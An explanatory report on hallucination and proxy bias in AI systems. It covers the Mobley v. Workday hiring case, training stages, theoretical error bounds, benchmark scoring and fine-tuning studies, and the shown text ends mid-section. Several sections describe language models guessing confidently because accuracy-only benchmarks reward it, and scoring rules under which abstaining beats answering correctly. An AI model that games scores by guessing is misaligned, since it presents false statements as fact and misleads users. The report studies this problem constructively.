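# How well fine-tuning and debiasing reduce hallucination and proxy bias in AI systems

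## What hallucination and proxy bias are, and where training can act on them

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. Proxy bias occurs when a system treats groups of people differently, without good reason, because it relies on inputs that stand in for race, sex or a similar characteristic. Developers try to correct both, mostly after a model's initial training, by training the model further and by changing data, decision thresholds, instructions and the numbers inside the running model.

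In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of hallucination. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. The prompt required a bare date, so nothing in the replies marked them as guesses.

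A hiring model can show proxy bias even if it never receives an applicant's race. It might, for example, lower the score of anyone who went to Morehouse, a historically Black college in Atlanta. That example is hypothetical, but a real lawsuit is similar. Derek Mobley, a Morehouse graduate, sued Workday, whose software screens job applications for other companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Mobley alleges that he was rejected more than 100 times, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. He also alleges that such software can infer race from inputs like zip code and college. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports in *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* that, before a hearing, the court asked who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service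 that screened out everyone from historically Black colleges. Mobley's claims remain allegations, and the litigation was still going in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination has to be both plausible and false. A misspelling is an error but not a hallucination, because nobody takes it for information. A vague answer that is true isn't a hallucination either, even if it is useless. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, illustrates this distinction with the answer "the capital of a European country" to a question about the capital of France.

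Researchers sort hallucinations by what they contradict. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text that the user supplied. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks for a summary of a passage about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, and the summary calls the friend Lucas. Letter-counting mistakes are also intrinsic. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3. An extrinsic hallucination is an error about the world, such as the invented birthday or the claim that Queen Urraca of Castile was the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, whose mother was Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. Zhang and colleagues separately classify replies that contradict themselves, such as one that first calls the NBA's commissioner Silver and later calls him Stern. A reader can catch these from the text alone, so in practice they are closer to intrinsic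 hallucinations.

The distinction affects what training can do. To avoid an intrinsic error, a model has to properly use text it already has. With an extrinsic error, the model may not contain the fact. In that case, a developer can only supply the fact or train the model to abstain by saying it does not know.

The boundaries of the definition of hallucination are unclear. Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which Japanese temple Jobs' mentor had returned to. The paragraphs did not name the temple, but the model answered "Eihei-ji". The survey counts this as an error against the input, although the answer adds to the text more than it contradicts it. The survey also treats every unverifiable claim as a hallucination, and acknowledges that others disagree. A hallucination rate, the share of answers or claims that are wrong, therefore depends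 partly on how a study defines hallucination and partly on how it scores factual answers.

### Protected attributes, proxies and the law

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which discrimination is illegal or considered wrong. US employment law protects race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information, according to *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, from the think tank Brookings.

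A proxy is an input that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it, such as a postcode, name, college or dialect. Several inputs can also act as a proxy together. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) give the example of browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender even if no single visit does. They measure the strength of the proxies in a dataset by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs. If that model does well, deleting the column for race or sex, known as "fairness through unawareness", removes little information because the remaining columns still contain it.

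Direct discrimination occurs when a system receives a protected attribute and treats people differently because of it. For example, changing only the race field changes the score. Proxy bias is an unwarranted difference between groups that arises through proxies, whether or not the system also receives the attribute.

Most of the disagreement is about the word "unwarranted". Until September 2017, the student lender Earnest scored refinancing applications partly on the average loan default rate of the applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in an *Assurance of Discontinuance* that settled its investigation, alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White applicants. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million. A lender could argue that the default rate helps predict risk. A critic could answer that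 it is an average over other people's loans, and that the lender can already see the applicant's own income and debts. Fairness metrics can measure differences between groups, but someone still has to decide which differences are acceptable.

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment requires intent to discriminate, and knowing that a policy hurts a protected group is not enough. To prove disparate impact, which does not require intent, the claimant must show that a neutral-looking practice has a significant effect on a protected group. The employer may respond that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that would work as well and that the employer refused. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out these steps for hiring software.

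In Mobley's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claims proceed. These two legal categories correspond only roughly to direct discrimination and proxy bias, since a vendor could discriminate intentionally through a proxy, for example by screening out Morehouse graduates to exclude Black applicants.

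Disparate impact also does not apply equally everywhere. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from the federal rule on credit discrimination, effective 21 July 2026, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that briefing in a court challenge will run into January 2027. For now, using an input like the applicant's college can expose an employer to a disparate impact claim that a lender no longer faces under that rule.

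### Scoring models and language models

Hallucination is a problem of language models. Proxy bias also occurs in the older and simpler scoring models that lenders, employers and hospitals use.

A scoring model usually starts from a table of past records. Each row is a person and each column an input, such as income or years of experience. One more column, the label, records whether the person repaid or defaulted, or was hired or rejected. A fitting procedure searches for the weights that reproduce the labels most closely. The fitted model then computes a score for each new applicant, and a threshold turns it into a decision. Many employers screen applicants with algorithms from the same few vendors. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4 million applications that had all passed through one vendor's algorithms.

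A proxy can get its weight from biased labels. Suppose recruiters used to hire 60 of every 100 qualified applicants from most colleges but only 30 of every 100 equally qualified applicants from Morehouse, because they held race against them. Even if the developer deletes the race column before fitting, the labels still contain the recruiters' decisions, and the model reproduces them by subtracting points for Morehouse. Ceccon and colleagues call this flaw in the labels "label bias." They find it in arrest records too, which reflect where police look, and in medical records, which miss illness in people who have trouble getting care. A proxy can also get its weight without fitting. People at Earnest, for example, chose the variables and weights of its early scorecard by hand.

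A language model takes in text as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than as separate columns. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and writes by picking one token after another. When a recruiter pastes in a CV and asks whether to interview the candidate, the name, the college and the style of writing are all part of the same sequence. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes a test based on this, which added one line about membership of a college's alumni tech network to anonymised CVs. In some versions the college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and in others it was Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White.

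### The stages of training

The first stage of training is pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens of text, largely from the web. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the token that came next more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the corpus. The weights begin as random numbers and end up encoding grammar, many facts, and associations such as the one between Morehouse and Black students. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions.

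False statements in the corpus are an obvious source of hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would produce errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true. Their proof uses the model as a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them random plausible falsehoods, and count the model as accepting a statement if it assigns it a probability above one divided by the number of possible falsehoods. The rate at which the model generates falsehoods is then at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements in this mixture:

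generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of falsehoods) − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and the paper argues that pretraining keeps it small. The fraction is also small for birthdays, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot classify those missing from its training text, and the classification error must be large. For such facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would escape the bound, but it would predict the training text very badly, and pretraining optimises prediction.

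Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on prompts paired with the answers they want. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally counts only the answer's tokens. The model learns to answer prompts rather than continue text, and it picks up the form, tone and habits of the examples.

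In preference optimisation, each training item is a prompt with two answers, one of them marked as better. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each answer, it computes how much the log-probability has changed relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. This change is Δ₊ for the preferred answer and Δ₋ for the other. Training minimises −log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap between the two changes. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the other answer's log-probability falls further.

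Reinforcement learning (RL) needs prompts and a scorer, but no example answers to imitate. The model writes its own answers, the scorer gives each a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences, or a program that compares the answer with a known fact. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthday four times and is right once. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answer scores 0.75 above average and each wrong answer 0.25 below. Training makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable, usually after dividing these differences by the group's standard deviation. If all four answers are wrong and earn 0, the comparison gives no training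 signal. Whoever writes the scoring rule decides how many points "I don't know" earns.

Developers often repeat or interleave these stages. Training a scoring model generally takes only one fit, which its owner can rerun with little compute.

### Where a correction can go

A developer can intervene at five points. Most research on bias describes them for bias alone, but each has a counterpart for hallucination.

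| Point | Against proxy bias | Against hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reweight or relabel past records, drop proxies, add examples that treat groups alike | Choose which facts, and which "I don't know" replies, the training examples contain |
| Training objective | Penalise differences between groups during fitting, or reward equal treatment | Reward correct statements and penalise false ones |
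| Output threshold | Move the score at which an applicant passes | Withhold an answer when the model's confidence is below a set level |
| Instruction | Tell the model to disregard race and sex | Tell the model to answer only if it knows |
| Activations | Neutralise the internal signal that separates the groups | Read or shift internal signals that track whether a statement is true |

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. Karvonen and Marks average them separately for inputs that signal each of two groups, and treat the difference between the two averages as a direction. While the model runs, they shift each new input's activations along that direction to the midpoint between the averages.

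Changes to the training data or objective alter the weights, so they stay with the model. The other three leave the weights alone, so the old behaviour returns once someone removes the instruction or the edit. A company that rents a language model over the internet can usually write instructions and decide what to do with the output, but it needs the model itself to edit activations. Instructions take the least effort of the five, but the birthday prompt, which already contained an instruction, shows that they don't guarantee the result.

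### Why the two problems belong together

This report discusses hallucination and proxy bias together partly because developers of language models often correct both in post-training, with the same kinds of examples, preference pairs and rewards. The more important reason is that, for both problems, a test score can improve either because the developer removed the cause of the error or because the model now behaves differently only on cases like those in the test.

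Suppose that after further training a model replies "I don't know" whenever someone asks for an obscure birthday. It may now respond to some internal sign that the fact is missing, or it may have only learned to decline questions about birthdays and will still invent the titles of people's dissertations. Similarly, a hiring model that gives a CV the same score whatever the applicant's name may have stopped relying on race, or only on names. Karvonen and Marks make a related distinction between methods that instruct a model to leave demographic information out of its decisions and methods that remove its ability to represent that information. Even for the second kind, only a test on cases unlike those used to build the correction can show how broadly it works.

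Hallucination is easier to test for than proxy bias, because anyone with the right record can check a fact such as a birthday. No record shows what score a graduate of Morehouse, a historically Black college, should have received, so auditors have to infer the bias by comparing applicants. An audit that varies only the applicants' names will pass a model that still marks down Morehouse graduates.

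## How factual errors are counted, and why scoring rules reward guessing

Checking one birthday against a record is easy, but summing up thousands of such checks in one number is harder because a model may also abstain, and researchers count abstentions in different ways. The same answers can make a model look careful or reckless, depending on the scoring rule. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so a rule that rewards guessing tends to favour models that guess.

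### Measures for short answers

Suppose a test has T questions with short answers. A grader sorts the replies into R right, W wrong, P partly right and N in which the model abstained. Four measures are common:

- accuracy = R ÷ T
- error rate over all questions = W ÷ T
- hallucination rate over non-correct replies = W ÷ (W + P + N)
- net score = 100 × (R − W) ÷ T

In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination rate" to mean the share of all questions answered wrongly. The last two measures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Two hypothetical models on a 100-question test show how far the measures can diverge.

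| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong | 18 | 6 |
| Abstained | 12 | 54 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 18% | 6% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 20% | 13% |
| Wrong, as a share of non-correct replies | 60% | 10% |
| Net score | 52 | 34 |

Model B has the better result on every error rate, while Model A has higher accuracy and a higher net score. Which one a user should prefer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as c right answers do good, A scores 70 − 18c and B scores 40 − 6c. The net score uses c = 1. The two models tie at c = 2.5, and B is the better choice when c is higher.

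The hallucination rate over non-correct replies is easy to misread. Suppose Model A learns ten of the twelve facts on which it used to abstain, and nothing else changes. It now has 80 right answers, 18 wrong answers and 2 abstentions. It makes the same number of errors as before, but its hallucination rate has risen from 60% to 90%. A model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones would have a rate of 100%. This rate is useful for measuring how often a model answers when it should have abstained, but it does not measure how often a user will see a false answer. Real rankings also differ by measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate.

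None of these measures can distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that has it but abstains. To do that, testers measure forced-answer accuracy by asking the same questions again, forbidding abstention and counting the share of right answers. If Model B now gets 72 right, it has about as much knowledge as Model A, but if it gets 43, it has less. The test is most useful before and after a training run, because a fall in forced-answer accuracy suggests that the model lost knowledge rather than just abstaining more often. On multiple-choice questions the figure includes lucky guesses, so a model with no relevant knowledge will still get about a quarter right when there are four options.

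### AA-Omniscience and its automatic judge

The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated agent running on GPT-5 drafted them from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the bad ones. It changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many correct answers, into a question about a 2020 Privy Council case. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a fact about the source, not about Python. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit models from the same family.

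The tested model has no web search or other tools. It is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. A second model then grades the reply. In one question, the tested model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

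Version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. In the firm's main index of model ability, accuracy on the benchmark counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. On this rule Model A earns 7 + 2 = 9 points and Model B earns 4 + 4.5 = 8.5, so A is still slightly ahead. But if Model A correctly answers one question it had abstained on, its accuracy rises, its hallucination rate also rises from 18 in 30 to 18 in 29, and its total falls from 9 to 8.997, so at that point it scores higher by abstaining than by answering correctly.

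Automatic judges also make mistakes. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did, but their instructions to it are not entirely consistent. In one example, the reference answer is "100 million" and the reply "100.2 million" counts as correct. In another, the reference is 28 and "28.1 million" counts as only partly correct because it gives more detail. A judge could reasonably grade a similar reply either way.

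Two sources give some evidence of how large such errors are. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, so that he could check every statement. He then tested language models as judges on false statements he had already identified. The best judge reached an F1 score of 0.93, where F1 combines the share of flagged statements that were false with the share of false statements that the judge flagged. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for several of its tests in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

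That is reassuring for rankings, but less so for the error rates of careful models. Suppose a judge marks 5% of right answers as wrong and 5% of wrong answers as right. It would count Model A's 18 errors as 20.6, which is 14% too many, and Model B's 6 errors as 7.7, which is 28% too many. The overcount is proportionally larger for B because B has more right answers per error. As training reduces a model's errors, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the measured error rate.

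### Long answers

A biography or a medical explanation is rarely all right or all wrong. The usual approach is to split it into single claims and check each one. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and it replied that he had completed it in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), under the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". This contains three claims. The university is right, but the year was 2001 and the title is invented, so two of the three claims are false. The hallucination rate is now a share of claims:

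hallucination rate over claims = unsupported claims ÷ all checked claims

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates this for biographies. A language model breaks the text into short statements, a search finds passages in Wikipedia, and a judge decides whether the passages support each statement. The score is the share of supported statements, averaged over the prompts that the model answered. An unsupported statement may be true but missing from Wikipedia. Each step can introduce errors. For example, the first step may produce a statement such as "he moved there in 1990", which nobody can check without the sentence before it.

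Scoring an answer by the share of its claims that are correct also rewards brevity. A reply that said only that Kalai wrote his dissertation at Carnegie Mellon would get a perfect score. VeriScore, published by Yixiao Song and colleagues in 2024, also measures how much the answer contains. It extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, leaving out advice and opinion, and checks them against web search results. It then combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a form of recall, the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. K is a typical number of claims for that kind of question. The final score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If K is 20, an answer with only two claims, both supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and scores 0.18. An answer with 20 claims, 17 of them supported, has a lower precision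 of 0.85 but a recall of 0.85, and scores 0.85.

### Why a base model makes errors

The measures above describe what a model does after training. The theory in Kalai and colleagues concerns what it will do after pretraining alone. In symbols, their lower bound is

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

with |V| valid statements, |E| plausible falsehoods and miscalibration δ. It follows from the two ways in which the model can fail as a classifier that accepts every statement with a probability above 1 ÷ |E|.

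1. It accepts some falsehoods. Say it accepts a fraction f of them. The model gives each of these a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, so together they make up at least f of what the model generates.
2. It rejects some valid statements. Say these make up a share m of the training distribution. If the model is calibrated, it also puts about m of its own probability on statements that the classifier rejects, and δ is the amount by which this can be off. The valid statements among them can account for at most |V| ÷ |E|, because none has a probability above 1 ÷ |E|. The rest of m must be on falsehoods.
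3. The model therefore generates falsehoods at a rate of at least f + m − |V| ÷ |E| − δ. Since valid statements and random falsehoods each make up half of the mixture that tests the classifier, the classification error is (f + m) ÷ 2, and f + m is twice that.

If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. The only date it misclassifies is the true one, which makes up half of the mixture, so the classification error is one half. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.73%.

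To get from one missing birthday to a rate for all birthdays, one has to estimate how many are missing. Alan Turing found a way to do this from the sample itself: the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. If many birthdays turn up only once in the training text, then many others probably didn't turn up at all. Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts with no pattern, where each prompt has one correct answer chosen at random and the training examples either give it or abstain. With a probability of at least 99%, the result is

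error ≥ s − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each prompt, and s is the number of prompts answered exactly once, divided by N. Without its correction terms, this formula gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of facts are seen once, the error rate is at least 20%. With the correction terms and s at 20%, the guaranteed minimum for a calibrated model is 18.9% with a billion training examples, but only 7.7% with a million. It is possible to construct a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above s, so calibration does not force the rate much higher.

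*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives an earlier version of the result, without prompts or abstentions. One of its examples is posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of these facts occur once in the training text, about half of the ones a calibrated model generates should be wrong. Most published articles appear on several web pages, so this statistical argument does not explain why models invent references. The paper suggests limited model capacity as one possible cause. The argument also does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model could learn.

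### What the bound does not cover

The bound does not meaningfully limit the error rate of a model that has learned to abstain. Such a model can have an error rate near zero without contradicting the inequality, because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text, which makes its δ large. "Calibrated" here has the unusual meaning that the model's probabilities match how often things occur in text. A model that outputs "I don't know" more often than people write it on the web is badly calibrated in this sense, even if its confidence perfectly matches its accuracy.

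Adding abstentions to the pretraining text does not help much, since the theorem already allows for them. A base model would learn to abstain about as often as the text does, whether or not it knew the answer. Reducing hallucination takes later training that departs from imitation. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know."

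Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no computable model can avoid hallucinating. They list all such models and all possible inputs, then define the "true" answer to each input as one that differs from the output of the model at the same position in the list. Every model is then wrong on at least one input. The argument works only if every output other than the true answer, including "I don't know", counts as a hallucination. It shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues accept, but not that a model must state falsehoods about the questions it cannot answer.

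### When guessing pays

If abstention is possible, why do models still guess after post-training? The answer in Kalai and colleagues is that most tests reward it. Suppose a scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer, a points for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. A model whose best answer has a probability q of being right expects

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−c) = q(1 + c) − c

from answering, and a from abstaining. Answering pays when q(1 + c) − c > a, which means

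q > (a + c) ÷ (1 + c)

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets both a and c to 0. The break-even confidence is then 0, so a guess raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Someone who guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and 997 wrong, which gives slightly higher accuracy than abstaining 1,000 times. Under the net score, the same guesses would lose about 994 points.

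| Scoring rule | a | c | Answer if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Half a point off for errors | 0 | 0.5 | 33% |
| AA-Omniscience net score | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Three points off for errors | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| 75% credit for abstaining | 0.75 | 0 | 75% |
| Nine points off for errors | 0 | 9 | 90% |

A penalty for errors and a credit for abstaining can produce the same threshold, as the two rules at 75% show. Developers can use such a rule to score tests or as a reward in reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

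Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks covering science, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Nine use right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable reply that contains a hallucination.

The effect appears in OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. Their net scores, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, would be −51 and −4.

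### Would regrading the benchmarks help?

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. They think that just adding more hallucination tests would not be enough, because the much larger number of accuracy tests would outweigh them. Stating the penalty matters because the right level of caution depends on the use. A wrong capacity limit for a lift, for example, could do far more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a model that guesses more scores best under others. Stating it lets one model do best under all of them by adjusting how often it abstains.

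Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added an experiment to the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Without a stated scoring rule, this reduced errors for all four models but also reduced accuracy, because the filter removes some correct answers and cannot add any. A developer who cared about the accuracy ranking would therefore leave it out. Kalai and colleagues report that stated rules give developers a reason to adopt the filter, and that under such rules GPT-5-mini also becomes more accurate than o4-mini, because it guesses when instructed to.

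The experiment shows that the scoring rule affects which method looks better. It did not compare models trained under each rule, so the claim that accuracy benchmarks are a main reason hallucination persists rests mostly on the argument about incentives. That argument is plausible, given how much developers care about rankings, but the size of the effect is unknown.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a language model cannot detect when a statement lacks a basis in fact. If so, a new scoring rule can only teach it the habit of saying "I don't know" where its training examples did. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's activations, or its answers to questions about its own answers, helped predict whether it was right. The SimpleQA figures also fit badly with the objection. Of the questions it attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right,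 against 24% for o4-mini. If it had abstained at random on half the questions, it should have lost about half of its right answers, yet it had nearly as many as o4-mini. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but gpt-5-thinking-mini seems, to some extent, to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. It may not do so on kinds of questions that its training did not include, so the objection still has some force there.

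Penalties for wrong answers can also reward a model for not answering. A model that abstained on every question in the first version of AA-Omniscience would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues reply that no model came close to this, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest a half-point penalty as a possible remedy. That would rank models that answer often above one that never answers, but it would also lower the confidence at which answering breaks even from 50% to 33%, which would encourage more guessing.

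Benchmarks can state a penalty for errors, but people who ask a chatbot a question do not. A model could therefore learn to be careful when a prompt includes a scoring rule and still guess when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students, who guess more in exams than in everyday life, and regard it as an advantage that a model could distinguish the two situations. This helps users only if the model answers ordinary questions as if errors were penalized, and stating rules on benchmarks does not by itself teach it to do that.

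Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search won't eliminate the problem, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who never published it. When a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess.

Adoption has been partial. Artificial Analysis's main index gives some weight to avoiding hallucinations, but twice as much to accuracy on the same questions. The index also includes HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions. Models are instructed to state their confidence in each answer, but the score counts only whether the answer is right.

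## How supervised fine-tuning adds or prevents factual errors

Post-training can encourage guessing before anyone scores the model on a benchmark. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) come from people or other models and contain many facts, and developers do not usually check whether the model learned them in pretraining. Suppose one example gives the birthday of someone who never appeared in the pretraining text. Training on this example makes the model more likely to give that date. The model may learn just that birthday, or it may learn to produce a date whenever someone asks for one.

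### Known and unknown facts

To find out which of these happens, researchers first have to establish what a model knew before the training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did so by asking PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, the same questions many times. The questions had short answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Because a base model only continues text, the researchers put four solved examples before each question to show the format, and they asked each question with ten different sets of examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

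| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | – | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | – | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

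Next they built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the trained models on other facts. Training could not supply the test answers, so a fall in accuracy meant that the model had become worse at using what it already had. With a half-and-half mixture, the model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy was 43.0% at the best stopping point, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data it had learned everything, and test accuracy was down to 38.8%. A simple formula fitted the results across all the mixtures:

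accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the training set is unknown examples and the model learns them all, the predicted fall is 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points, which matches the observed fall.

Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on other kinds of questions. For example, training on unknown locations could lower accuracy on questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of giving answers its knowledge does not support.

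Stopping fine-tuning early avoids most of the harm from examples whose facts the model doesn't already know, because it learns those examples last. Removing them makes little difference if training stops early, but prevents most of the decline in accuracy if training continues. Another remedy is to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". A model trained this way attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and further training no longer reduced that accuracy. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

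Training only on the facts a model knows best does not always give the highest accuracy. A training set of "maybe known" facts gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for "highly known" ones, apparently because the model got practice retrieving facts it could not reliably recall. But Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that training on facts the model stored poorly can do harm, even if they were all in the pretraining text. It can lead the model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer. Using more examples can also reduce accuracy. Ye, Yang and colleagues report in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse on factual questions than models trained on 240.

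### Losing facts the model already had

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three open models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained each model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts about places, capitals and creative works. They held out other highly known facts to test whether the model would still get them right after training.

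In the smallest model, accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% within the first one or two passes, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained on the known facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop. The two larger models ended at 85–86% after ordinary training and at 95–97% after training on known facts only. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model had previously got right only some of the time, dropping from about 63% to 45% in Llama.

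Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This is much narrower than the usual meaning because it excludes errors such as a birthday invented for someone whose real birthday the model never learned, the kind of error that the theory of pretraining predicts. Their test is also close to a measure of forced-answer accuracy, so a training method could score perfectly on it and still produce a model that guesses whenever it lacks a fact.

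### Two ways to keep the old facts

The first remedy is to update only some of the model's weights. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Earlier research linked stored facts to the feed-forward part in particular. Kaplan and colleagues froze one part, trained the other, and compared the results with ordinary SFT.

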